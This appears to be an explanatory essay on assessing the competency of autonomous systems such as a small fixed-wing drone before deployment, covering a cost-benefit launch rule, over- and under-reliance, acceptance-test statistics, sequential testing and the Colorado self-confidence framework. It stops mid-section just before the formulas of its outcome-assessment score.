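# Competency assessment of autonomous systems for the decision to deploy

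## The deployment decision and the terms needed to discuss it

Competency assessment means estimating what an autonomous system can achieve on a particular task in particular conditions. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for at least part of a job, such as a drone that plans its own route or a robot that finds its own way through a building. Designers use competency assessments to find weaknesses, while the people who deploy these systems need them to decide whether to go ahead, often on the day and with little time.

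In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) simulated two small missions that illustrate this decision. A supervisor has a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 2.6 m and a mass of 2.6 kg. Six targets are scattered across the mission area, and passing within 25 m of a target counts as a visit. The drone has 60 seconds, about as long as its battery would last at full thrust. The forecast is calm air for the first mission and a steady wind of 7.07 m/s for the second. Before each launch, the supervisor wants to know whether the drone will finish with at least 40% of its battery, whether it will reach the first target within 20 seconds, and whether it will visit at least four targets.

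The mission is artificially short. Conlon and colleagues limited it to one minute to keep the training of the drone's software manageable, but the Raven, a military drone of similar size, can fly for more than an hour. The supervisor's position is realistic, though. Soldiers need only 10 days of training to operate a Raven, so they may know little about how it behaves in bad weather.

### Terms

The *operator* is the person who decides whether to send the system on a task and is responsible for the result. Operators are often not engineers. The *task* is the job the operator gives the system, in this case visiting as many of the six targets as possible within a minute. An *outcome of interest* is a result the operator cares about. Conlon and colleagues use three: the battery left at the end, the time to the first target and the number of targets visited. Improving one can worsen another,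 since a detour to one more target uses battery.

For each outcome the operator needs a *competency standard*, the least acceptable value, written z\*. If fewer than three visits would make the mission a failure, then z\* = 3. For the time to the first target, where less is better, the standard is the longest wait the operator would accept. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) also mentions company policy, design specifications and professional bodies as sources of standards. The same drone on the same afternoon may be almost certain to visit two targets but have almost no chance of visiting five, so the assessment depends heavily on the standard.

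*Context* means the environment, hardware, starting state and constraints under which the system does the task. For the drone, that includes the wind, the airframe, the launch point, the full battery and the 60-second limit. *Nominal conditions* are those the designers planned for and expect the system to meet. *Off-nominal conditions* lie outside that range, whether foreseen (strong wind) or not (an unknown obstacle). Conlon and colleagues treat calm air as nominal and the 7.07 m/s wind as off-nominal. Whether a wind speed is off-nominal depends on the aircraft. At about 25 km/h, this wind is a moderate breeze on the Beaufort scale. An airliner's crew would barely notice it, but it seriously disturbs a 2.6 kg drone.

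### Why competency belongs to a system in a context

*Competency* is the degree to which a system can achieve specified outcomes on a given task in a given context. It therefore depends on the task and context as well as the system. Israelsen and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck's software chooses every turn but has no influence over the layout of the roads, which can decide whether the doughnuts arrive. The same software could be competent in one town but not in another. Israelsen and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon, who compared rational behavior to scissors whose two blades are the structure of the task environment and the computing ability of whoever acts in it.

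Some changes of context hardly matter. If the truck carries bread instead of doughnuts, the job is about as hard as before. But a new demand to save fuel or avoid potholes could matter a lot if the designers never allowed for it. Every design rests on assumptions, and when one fails, the chance of success often drops sharply. Nobody can list all the assumptions in advance or predict which will matter.

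A useful statement of competency therefore includes the conditions under which it holds. Israelsen and colleagues give a good example, in which the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km, with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies the same principle to robots that handle objects. Validating a robot with one gripper, payload or workspace does not establish that it will cope with another, and a label like "indoor operation" leaves out most of what affects the risk. In simulation, the drone visited three targets almost every time in calm air but anywhere from none to four in the wind, so a claim that it can visit three targets needs to specify the wind conditions.

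Because context changes, the time of the assessment matters too. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish assessment before, during and after a task. Before a delivery, the dispatcher can use it to decide whether the truck should leave at all. If a road closes along the way, the dispatcher can assess again. Afterwards, an assessment can show whether the software or hardware needs an upgrade. The launch decision depends on the assessment made before the task, but that forecast can become outdated once the drone is in the air. A ground robot can stop while its operator reconsiders, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, as Conlon and colleagues point out, so its supervisor has less room to correct a bad launch decision.

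### A rule for the decision

Suppose the operator has settled on a standard, so that the mission either succeeds or fails. Let *p* be the probability of success, *B* the benefit of success, and *L* the loss from failure. Let *A* be the value of the best alternative, which might be waiting for the wind to drop or doing the job by hand. On average, sending the drone is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The operator should send it when that is at least as good as the alternative:

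*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ *A*

Rearranging gives the least probability of success that justifies deployment:

*p* ≥ (*A* + *L*)/(*B* + *L*)

Suppose *B* = 10, *L* = 40 and *A* = 2, all in the same units. The threshold is then 42/50, or 0.84. A drone with a 90% chance of success is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average, which is more than the alternative's 2. With an 80% chance it is worth 8 − 8 = 0, so the operator should wait. The threshold is high mainly because a failure loses four times what a success gains.

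As the loss grows, the threshold climbs toward certainty:

| Loss from failure (*L*) | Least probability of success | Greatest tolerable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 90 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 190 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

*B* = 10 and *A* = 2 throughout.

The last column equals (*B* − *A*)/(*B* + *L*), so each doubling of *B* + *L* halves the failure rate the operator can accept. Distinguishing a system that succeeds 96% of the time from one that succeeds 92% of the time takes far more trials than distinguishing 60% from 20%. The operator therefore needs the most precise estimate when a mistake would do the most harm.

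The threshold also depends on the value of the alternative, *A*. If the operator could do the job by hand fairly easily, so that *A* = 6, the threshold rises from 0.84 to 0.92. If somebody is lying injured in the search area and waiting would do harm valued at 20, then *A* = −20 and the threshold falls to 0.40, so deployment can be worthwhile even with a poor chance of success.

The rule is simplified: it treats success as all or nothing and uses averages, which suit an operator who flies many missions better than one who owns a single drone and can't replace it, though the second operator can set *L* higher. Even so, it requires more information than people tend to supply on their own. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, recruited 112 people online and asked whether they would want a robot to do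 various chores in their home. A few described personal cut-offs. One said that an estimated success rate "below 70% felt iffy". With *B* = 10 and *A* = 2, a cut-off of 70% is right for a loss of about 17. It is much too lenient for a loss of 40, and too strict if the worst outcome is a carrot on the floor. In a smaller in-person study, one participant worried about a soup can landing on a ceramic tile floor, a concern about *L*, which a success rate doesn't measure.

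### Over-reliance and under-reliance

An operator can make two kinds of error. *Over-reliance* is sending the system when its chance of success is below the threshold, and *under-reliance* is holding it back when the chance is above the threshold. With the numbers used so far, launching at a 60% chance of success leaves the operator 12 units worse off, on average, than staying on the ground. Staying on the ground at a 95% chance forgoes an average of 5.5 units. Under-reliance is easier to overlook because it doesn't cause a crash.

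Older research calls these errors misuse and disuse, terms that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to Parasuraman and Riley (1997). In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) extend Parasuraman and Riley's terms to autonomous agents, including a third, abuse, which means choosing to apply a system where it doesn't belong. In a decision to deploy, abuse is hard to separate from over-reliance.

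*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions work for advice that is plainly right or wrong, but less well for a launch, where a sound decision can still end in a crash. At a 90% chance of success, one justified flight in ten fails. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) fits launches better because it compares the operator with a rational decision maker who relies on a machine when doing so maximizes gains or minimizes losses, the same comparison used in the rule.

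*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real examples of both errors. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See attribute misuse to trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and disuse to trust that falls short of them.

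The same kind of person can rely on an automated aid too much or too little. Dzindolet and colleagues describe two sets of experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 slides, each shown for three quarters of a second, with a computer aid that reported whether a soldier was there. Students who saw the aid's answer before giving their own tended to rely on it too much. In the other experiments, students answered before seeing the aid's answer, and later chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. The stakes were much lower than with aircraft, but the results make it hard to divide people into those who trust automation and those who are wary of it.

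### What one good performance tells an operator

Judging *p* by eye is hard partly because people judge machines in a way that works well for judging each other. A pilot who can land in a crosswind can almost certainly land in still air, so an observer can learn a lot from one difficult landing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has warned for years that this inference fails with machines. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he gave the example of chess programs that could beat any human but could not explain a move or teach the game, as a strong human player can. More recently, in remarks that MIT News reproduces, he said that seeing a robot do one thing well "fools us" into assuming it has a human's general competence.

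Experiments support at least his claim about the people. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now very old. Its success on a problem was not correlated with how hard humans found it, but participants expected it to be. They rated the model lower after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. In a second experiment, participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, with feedback after each. Humans were better on one set of problems (78% against 66%) and the AI was much better on the other (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. When the AI had a name and a chatty, human-like presentation, 34% of participants ended up giving it all the work, compared with 15% when it appeared as a plain black box.

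*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI agent's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that those abilities don't.

A more capable system can perform worse in use if it leads people to overestimate what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first is good only for arithmetic uses it only for that, but is impressed enough by the second to use it for all of mathematics, and so gets more errors. Vafa and colleagues used nearly 19,000 judgments to model how people generalize from one answer to another. Their model implied that where mistakes have serious consequences, the more capable language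 models of the time could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

Those studies concern software that answers questions. There is less evidence on robots, and it is slightly more favorable to human judgment. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people watch a household robot or a simulated self-driving car either succeed at two tasks or fail at both. This changed their trust in it for tasks they had not seen. The change was larger for similar tasks, so people do discriminate, but trust also changed across categories, for example from picking up objects to moving around a room. For the drone, similar tasks are probably the bigger worry. A flight in calm air and a flight in wind look like the same task, so an operator who has watched the first go well has a natural reason to expect the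 same of the second.

So *p* has to be based on more than an impression, and there are three main views on what that basis should be. The first is that the operator should deploy a system once it has passed its acceptance tests, which are pass-or-fail trials against requirements fixed in advance. The second is that the decision should depend on a forecast of the outcomes the operator asks about, made for this task in today's context. The third is that the operator should deploy the system only in conditions that the evidence already covers.

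## The case for testing against fixed requirements

With an acceptance test, the difficult decisions come well before launch. Months earlier, someone writes down what the drone must do, such as visit at least three of six targets in at least 90% of flights. Testers fly it, count the successes and declare a pass or a fail. The operator, who may have had ten days of training, can deploy the drones that passed and hold back the rest without having to interpret anything.

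Much of the appeal of this approach comes from setting the requirement before testing. A developer who sees the results first can choose a flattering measure or find a reason to leave out the flights that went badly. Agreeing on the requirement and the number of trials in advance prevents both. Independent testers also help, since they don't benefit from a pass. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is mainly for independent government test teams, recommends government-owned simulators to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. A numerical requirement can also go into a contract, so the supplier knows what to build and the buyer has grounds to refuse delivery, which a promise of "good performance in wind" wouldn't provide.

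Fixed tests also treat competing systems alike. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leads an international effort to develop such tests for small drones. Its *Standard Test Methods for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* is meant to help manufacturers, buyers and users evaluate the drones objectively. The apparatus is cheap and easy to build anywhere, so NIST considers results directly comparable across sites and dates. Users, developers and test administrators have an equal say in writing the methods. If each manufacturer instead supplied a forecast from its own simulator, a buyer would be comparing the simulators as much as the drones.

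*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 methods of judging robot behavior and concludes that rules written in advance are repeatable and take few resources to apply, but are credible only where they represent the task accurately.

### How many trials a pass takes

Testers see only a sample of the drone's flights, not its true success rate, so luck can make it look better or worse than it is. Engineers call the chance of passing a bad system the consumer's risk, and the chance of failing a good one the producer's risk. Reducing both to zero would take an infinitely long test, according to SaRS's *Reliability Demonstration Plans*.

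The two sides therefore have to agree on four numbers: a success rate that deserves a pass, a lower rate that deserves a fail, and the risk that each side will bear. STAT T&E COE's *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013) has an example with rates of 90% and 80% and a risk of 10% on each side. The plan that fits is 86 trials with at most 12 failures. If each flight fails independently with probability *q*, the chance of passing is

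*P*(pass) = Σ (86 choose *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)⁸⁶⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0 to 12

A drone with a true success rate of 90% passes about nine times in ten, and one with a rate of 80% passes about one time in ten. The outcome is less predictable between those rates, and a drone at 85% passes slightly less than half the time. Allowing only 8 failures would cut the 80% drone's chance of passing to less than 1%, but would also fail the 90% drone about half the time. If the number of trials is fixed, reducing the risk of passing a poor drone increases the risk of failing a good one, and vice versa, so only more trials can reduce both.

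A simpler plan allows no failures at all. Suppose the drone succeeds on each flight with probability *R*, independently of the other flights. Its chance of *n* successes in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. If *R* is the required reliability, a drone that falls short of it has an even smaller chance of a clean run. For a confidence level *C*, testers choose *n* so that this chance is no more than 1 − *C*:

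*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

*n* ln(*R*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*)

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*)

The inequality reverses in the last step because ln(*R*) is negative. For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, *n* must be at least 2.996/0.1054 = 28.4, so the drone needs 29 flights without a failure.

| Required reliability (*R*) | Clean trials at 90% confidence | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 14 | 18 |
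| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Jose (2023) calls this the success run theorem, and the documentation for the software library "reliability" gives the same figure of 2,995. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate the requirement allows, so cutting that rate to a tenth takes ten times as many flights. The operator whose threshold was 84% needs only 18 flights. Flying 299 times takes about five hours in the air if each flight lasts a minute, and about 300 hours if each lasts an hour.

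"95% confidence" means that a drone that doesn't meet the requirement would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It's easy to misread as meaning that a drone that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement.

The zero-failure plan requires few flights, but it often rejects a supplier's drone that exceeds the requirement. A drone with a true success rate of 95% fails half as often as a 90% requirement allows, yet it has only a 23% chance of completing 29 flights without a failure. Even a drone with a 99% success rate fails the test a quarter of the time. A plan that allows one failure rejects fewer of these drones, but needs 46 flights for the same confidence.

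### A current example

Software companies routinely put a hard pass-or-fail check before a release. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, argues that robotics has no established equivalent and proposes one for factory arms that pick up objects and put them down. The gate runs in a physics simulator, where the controller faces 68 scenarios. Twenty are ordinary, 15 are edge cases such as heavy or transparent objects, 10 are deliberately hostile (dim light, clutter, a slippery surface), and 23 vary the lighting, colors, positions and camera. To pass, a controller has to meet all five of these thresholds:

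| Measure | Threshold | What it allows in 68 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp success rate | at least 92% | 5 failures |
| Average cycle time | at most 1.1 times the baseline | depends on the baseline |
| Collisions | none | none |
| Drop rate | at most 3% | 2 drops |
| Missed grasp rate | at most 1.2 times the baseline | depends on the baseline |

The last threshold looks reasonable but can give odd results. If the baseline is the scripted controller that Kim uses for comparison, which missed no grasps in these scenarios, the limit is 1.2 times zero, which is zero. A single missed grasp would then fail a controller that would pass on success rate alone.

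Requiring a system to meet all five thresholds prevents strength in one area from hiding failure in another. ROBOGATE also computes a weighted score out of 100. A version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, picked up no objects and fails under the five thresholds, but it still scored 49, largely by avoiding collisions and finishing quickly.

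The same trained network had succeeded in 97.65% of runs on LIBERO, a standard benchmark that uses a different simulator. Kim concludes that deployers need a gate of their own. The result is a good reason to retest a system somewhere other than where its developer trained it. But all seven networks that Kim tried scored zero, even in ordinary scenes, and a result that uniform could come partly from a mismatch in cameras or in how the simulator interpreted the networks' commands. Kim rules out a faulty setup because the scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios, but that controller may not depend on camera images in the way the networks do.

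### Writing requirements for behavior

A gate needs someone to specify the right behavior in advance. The Department of Defense says that, in theory, a good set of requirements is enough for one organization to build an acceptable system and another to test it. That works for hardware, power and communications but often fails for autonomous behavior. The guidebook's example is a robot arm that has to avoid objects while it reaches for a tool. If the engineers spell everything out, they end up with contradictions, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" alongside "the arm shall grasp the tool". They can try listing the forbidden objects, but the list can't include everything that might turn up in the workspace. If they instead drop the details as untestable and keep only a high-level statement, it tells the designer too little.

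Requirements are difficult to write because the right action depends on circumstances that nobody fully knows when the requirements are due. People fill such gaps with common sense, but for an autonomous system someone has to write down assumptions that a human crew would not need to hear.

Even with a good requirement, testers have to decide under which conditions to test it. The guidebook distinguishes the realism of each test from coverage, the range of conditions under which testers understand the system. Repeating one test many times shows how much the results vary but little about other conditions. For an outdoor system, the relevant factors include temperature, wind, visibility, terrain, vegetation, bystanders, other vehicles and possible enemy actions. The department estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Testers can count on a human operator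 to notice a change and adjust, but they have to test whether an autonomous system can. Learned components make this harder because testers may have no physical model for predicting how they will behave between the tested conditions.

The department's answer includes testing whole missions. Testers put the system into realistic scenarios alongside crewed and uncrewed equipment and expose it to threats both singly and in combination. These tests come closer to what an operator wants to know, because a drone can meet each navigation and battery requirement separately and still run out of time on the way to the fourth target. But the guidebook says that mission tests are expensive and slow to organize, can't represent every threat, and require an early decision about how the system will be used, which is hard when the technology is changing quickly. A program can afford only a few such tests,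 and the table of clean trials shows that a few successes establish little.

### What a pass leaves out

A drone that lands with 41% of its battery and one that lands with 70% both meet a requirement of 40%. The operator would much rather know the difference, especially if the wind might pick up. Wan and colleagues describe a way to record it that researchers use when they write requirements in formal logic. A program computes the distance between the result and the limit, rather than just a pass or fail. If a gripper has to close within 0.25 m of a table, closing at 0.2 m and at 0.05 m both meet the requirement, but 0.05 m scores higher because it is further from the limit.

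A pass also doesn't show how bad the failures are. One drone might visit three or four targets on 92% of its flights and two on the rest. Another might visit all six on 92% of its flights and crash on the rest. Both satisfy "at least three targets in 90% of flights", but an operator who owns only one drone would strongly prefer the one that doesn't crash.

Conditions that the test didn't sample can matter even more, because the choice of conditions largely determines the result. If ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios were a random sample of working conditions, passing all of them would put the controller's reliability above 95% with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule. But Kim also ran a scripted controller on the same model of arm in 10,000 conditions, spread evenly over wide ranges of friction, weight, object size and other factors, and it succeeded in only 33.3%. Neither figure is the success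 rate in a particular factory, where most parts might or might not be light and easy to grip.

One operator's requirement may not suit another, whether in the number of targets or in the success rate. By the deployment rule, with the same *B* and *A* as before, ROBOGATE's 92% requirement suits an operator who would lose 90 from a failure. It rejects robots that would be useful to an operator who would lose only 10, and passes some that aren't good enough for one who would lose 190. A fixed requirement assumes a single loss from failure, so operators who face different losses get the same verdict.

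### Whether testers can sample missions at all

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) makes a more fundamental objection. The paper comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. It argues that a system can be in too many situations to test them all, counting its inputs, its memory, the mission and the actions open to it. Testers also can't safely infer how the system will behave between tested points, since a small change in input can produce a large change in behavior. Testers usually deal with this by testing a random sample, but they need a distribution to draw it from. For autonomous systems that distribution is probably unknown, even without an enemy trying to create unusual situations.

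If condition *i* comes up with frequency *wᵢ* and the system succeeds in it with probability *pᵢ*, the overall success rate is the sum of *wᵢpᵢ*. Suppose the drone succeeds on 95% of calm days and 40% of windy ones. If nine days in ten are calm, its overall rate is 89.5%, above the operator's threshold of 84%. If only half are calm, the rate is 67.5%, below the threshold. More test flights would give the operator better estimates of the 95% and the 40%, but not of how often it is windy. With two kinds of weather, the operator can look that up in climate records, but no such records exist for how often a delivery robot will meet a child carrying a large mirror.

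Sparrow and colleagues conclude that mission results alone can't establish that a system's decisions are dependable. Testers also have to see how the system makes them, by recording its sensor data, its interpretation of that data, its predictions and its reasons for selecting an action. The paper's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The investigation was still open, but early reports suggested that the car had detected her and not tried to avoid her. Several explanations would look the same from outside but need different repairs. The car might have misclassified her as something harmless like a plastic bag, misjudged where she was or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognized the danger and left the response to the human driver, because its alarms were so often false.

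They don't extend the argument to every machine. Anti-lock brakes also make decisions, but they use so few inputs that ordinary testing is effective. Engineers already accept some systems on evidence other than repeated trials. For example, the military fields equipment containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million. Under the zero-failure rule, showing this by trials alone would take about three million trials without a failure.

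The account of the problem has held up better than the proposed solution. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which is much the same idea as that solution, but calls it emerging and says that resources for it are lacking. It also warns that the recordings may not make learned components understandable. An internal record can explain a failure, and sometimes show that a success was lucky, but it doesn't by itself give the operator the probability that the system will succeed the next time it is used.

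### Mapping performance and grading the runs

The testers' best reply is that good testing is meant to map performance across conditions, not to produce one average. An operator who knows today's wind can use such a map without knowing how often the wind blows. With the figures above, the drone should fly on calm days, when its 95% is above the threshold, and stay grounded on windy ones. The Defense Department's rules already require the statistical techniques for making this kind of map. Testers list the factors that might matter, choose combinations that reveal as much as possible about each factor and how they interact, and use early results to decide where to test next. They might spread the 29 flights over several wind speeds and fit a curve, instead of flying them all in calm air. In Kim's simulations, for example, the arm's success rate rose from under 10% on the most slippery objects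 to over 70% on those with the most grip.

How well this answers Sparrow and colleagues depends on how smoothly performance changes. A slightly stronger wind probably makes a small drone perform slightly worse, so testers can reasonably fit a curve through results at a few wind speeds. A camera system's performance can change abruptly. It might recognize a person in a red coat but not in a patterned one, and testers may not have thought to list coats as a factor. Sparrow and colleagues specifically doubted that designed experiments could guarantee adequate coverage of such systems. The testers have the stronger argument for wind, payload and battery, but not for perception in cluttered places.

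Mapping takes many flights because each condition needs its own. Sequential testing reduces the number by letting testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005) describes a scheme in which testers draw a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. Testers can't apply an ordinary statistical test after every flight, however, because each look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for evidence.

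Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, solve this for runs that earn partial credit instead of a pass or a fail. Their method, N-SCORE, compares two robot controllers, an old one and a new one. Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. The method works like a series of bets that the new controller is better:

1. The tester starts with a stake of *X* = 1.
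2. Before each pair of runs, the method chooses a bet size *ξ* between 0 and 1, using only the earlier results.
3. Each controller does the task once, scoring *r*₀ (old) and *r*₁ (new), and *X* is multiplied by 1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀).
4. If *X* reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the acceptable risk of a false alarm, the tester stops and declares the new controller better. If the trials run out first, there is no verdict.

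For a 5% risk, the stake has to reach 20. If the new controller is no better than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, whatever the betting strategy. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it will ever reach 20 to one in 20, so the tester can check after every pair. If the new controller always scored 0.8 and the old one 0.5, with bets of 0.5, the stake would grow by 15% each time and reach 20 after 22 pairs.

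Partial credit helps because two failures can be very different. On a pass-or-fail scale, a robot that completes 90% of a job and a robot that never moves both score zero, and the tester learns nothing from comparing them. Snyder and colleagues applied several methods to runs from an earlier study of robots doing household tasks such as putting away fruit and cutting an apple. These are the total numbers of runs each method needed over five simulated tasks and five on real robots:

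| | Fixed number of runs | Best sequential pass-or-fail test | N-SCORE with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

On real hardware, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 43% fewer runs than the fixed plan and 24% fewer than the best pass-or-fail method. In two of the hardware tasks, partial credit could separate the controllers within 50 runs each, but the pass-or-fail tests couldn't. Most of the gain seems to come from the partial credit rather than N-SCORE itself, since an older general-purpose method needed 604 and 260 runs with the same partial scores. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on some other data, especially where two controllers were similar and their results varied a lot.

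An acceptance test usually compares one system with a fixed standard rather than with another system. The same betting scheme works here if the required average score replaces *r*₀. For the drone, the score could be the share of the six targets visited, with a required average of one half. Meeting that average does not show that the drone is consistent, because a drone that visits all six targets on half its flights and none on the others has the same average as one that visits three every time. The guarantee also depends on independent runs under the same mix of conditions, so if the drone is tested only in calm air, the result applies only to calm air, even if the scheme makes the test faster.

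Testers who record how many targets the drone visits on every flight, not only whether it passed, can later calculate a success rate for any standard an operator asks about. This loses some of the protection of a requirement fixed in advance, because someone can search the results for a standard the drone happens to meet. Statisticians can correct for that, but they then need wider margins of error or more flights. No correction helps an operator who faces a wind speed far from any the testers tried, or who wants the drone to visit the targets in an order nobody has flown.

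## The case for forecasting the outcomes an operator asks about

An operator about to launch a drone has a specific question, such as "will it visit three or more targets today?" Supporters of forecasting think the operator should get an answer to that exact question, given the task, the standard for success and the wind that afternoon. They also want the answer to include how likely success is, because an operator may decide differently when a drone will probably succeed than when it will almost certainly succeed. To produce this forecast, a computer simulates the mission many times under the day's conditions and gives the operator a summary of the results.

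In principle, simulation can cover flights that testers never made. If the drone has flown only in calm air and in a 10 m/s wind, an operator can simulate it in a 6 m/s wind, or with the targets in a new order. In the drone study, Conlon and colleagues described the simulated aircraft by 18 quantities, including the wind, air temperature and payload, so an operator could set those to their current values.

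An operator can also change the question quickly. A set of simulated flights took about 47 seconds to run on a laptop, and analyzing the results took about half a millisecond. An operator who learns that four targets are out of reach can ask about three without waiting for new simulations. Testers can reuse recorded flights in the same way, but only for the conditions in which those flights took place.

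Israelsen and colleagues add an argument from other fields of engineering, where engineers calculate a design's margin and have more confidence in the design when the margin is large and the uncertainties are small. An autonomous system could do a similar calculation for each task. The main alternative is to check the system's design assumptions one by one, but nobody can list them all. Simulating the whole task shows the operator how the assumptions together affect the result, at least for those the simulator represents.

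### From competency boundaries to a DARPA program

In 2015, Andrew Hutchins, Mary Cummings and colleagues proposed a display that would show operators a machine's "self-confidence" in its sensing, planning and actions, and thus the limits of its competency. The term refers to a self-assessment, an estimate that a system computes of its own competency. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) points out, however, that in this early version experts had to set the values by hand, in advance, for every situation the machine might meet.

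Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder set out to automate the estimate. Their framework, factorized machine self-confidence, uses information that a system already produces when it plans a task. Matthew Aitken proposed a score for expected outcomes in 2016. *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) then introduced the more general score that the drone study uses. The drone in that earlier paper had only one target, and the questions were whether it could hold its altitude and keep its sensors on the target area.

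The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for much of the later work. It announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning program in January 2019. According to DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the goal was to build machine learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to people in an easily understood form. The program manager, Jiangying Zhou, wanted operators to know when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it and which of several machines to send.

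Zhou's example was a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One is 90% accurate at telling a person from an object and has attempted it more than 1,000 times in such conditions. The other is 99% accurate but has attempted it fewer than 100 times. If the second car made one mistake in 99 attempts, its true accuracy is very probably above 95%, so the rider should choose it despite its shorter record. But ten attempts can't produce a 99% accuracy figure, so if the car had made only ten, the rider would want to know where the figure came from.

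The program, which has since ended, aimed at more than a forecast of success. DARPA's *CAML* page also wanted systems to have knowledge of the conditions in which they learned their abilities and the situations in which their strategies apply. Israelsen and colleagues list four properties that the research teams had to find ways to measure:

- coverage, or whether the assessment includes everything that affects competency
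- correctness, or whether it gets the effect of each influence right
- fidelity, or whether it predicts the level of competency accurately
- reliability, or whether the system then maintains that level

### The five factors

The Colorado framework divides self-assessment into five factors:

| Factor | Question | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did the system translate the operator's wishes into the right task? | Proposal |
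| Model | Does its model of the world match what happens? | Working measure since 2024 |
| Solver | Is its method of choosing actions good enough for this task? | Implemented |
| Outcomes | Are the likely results good enough for the operator? | Implemented |
| Experience | What do past attempts at this task or similar ones suggest? | Proposal |

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) reported in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* that researchers had fully implemented and validated only the measures of outcomes and solver quality. Conlon and colleagues added a measure for the model, and a robot can use this measure to decide when to reassess itself during a task. Intent and experience remain much harder to measure. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking whether a system's description of a task includes all of the operator's goals.

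Solver quality matters because a computer usually can't examine every possible course of action, so it has to use an approximate plan. Israelsen and colleagues judge the approximation by comparing the spread of its simulated results with the spread from a slower planner that they trust. Running the trusted planner every time would remove the benefit of using a faster one, so they train a statistical model to predict how the trusted planner would perform on a new task.

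They also show how an outcome score can mislead without this check. Their doughnut truck had a good chance of success on a road network with several escape routes. But when the planner had not finished planning, every simulated delivery fell short of the standard, and the outcome score dropped to its minimum of −1. A dispatcher who saw only that score might blame the roads and cancel the delivery, even though the truck only needed more time to plan.

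### How generalized outcome assessment works

Generalized outcome assessment (GOA) is the framework's main measure of outcomes. It produces a score from −1 to 1 in the following steps:

1. Simulate the whole task many times, with the system's own software choosing the actions. Each run is a *rollout*. The simulator or learned model that predicts the effects of the actions is the *world model*.
2. Calculate the share of rollouts, *P*(*z*), that end in each outcome *z*.
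3. Number the outcomes so that a higher number is better. The count of targets visited already works this way, but times need reversing because less is better. Designers can also group outcomes, for example into bands of 10% of battery.
4. Set the operator's competency standard, z\*.
5. Add up how far the rollouts reach above the standard (*U*) and how far they fall below it (*L*), weighting each distance by its share of the rollouts.
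6. Combine *U* and *L* into a score, and translate the score into a phrase such as "good confidence".

The formulas are:

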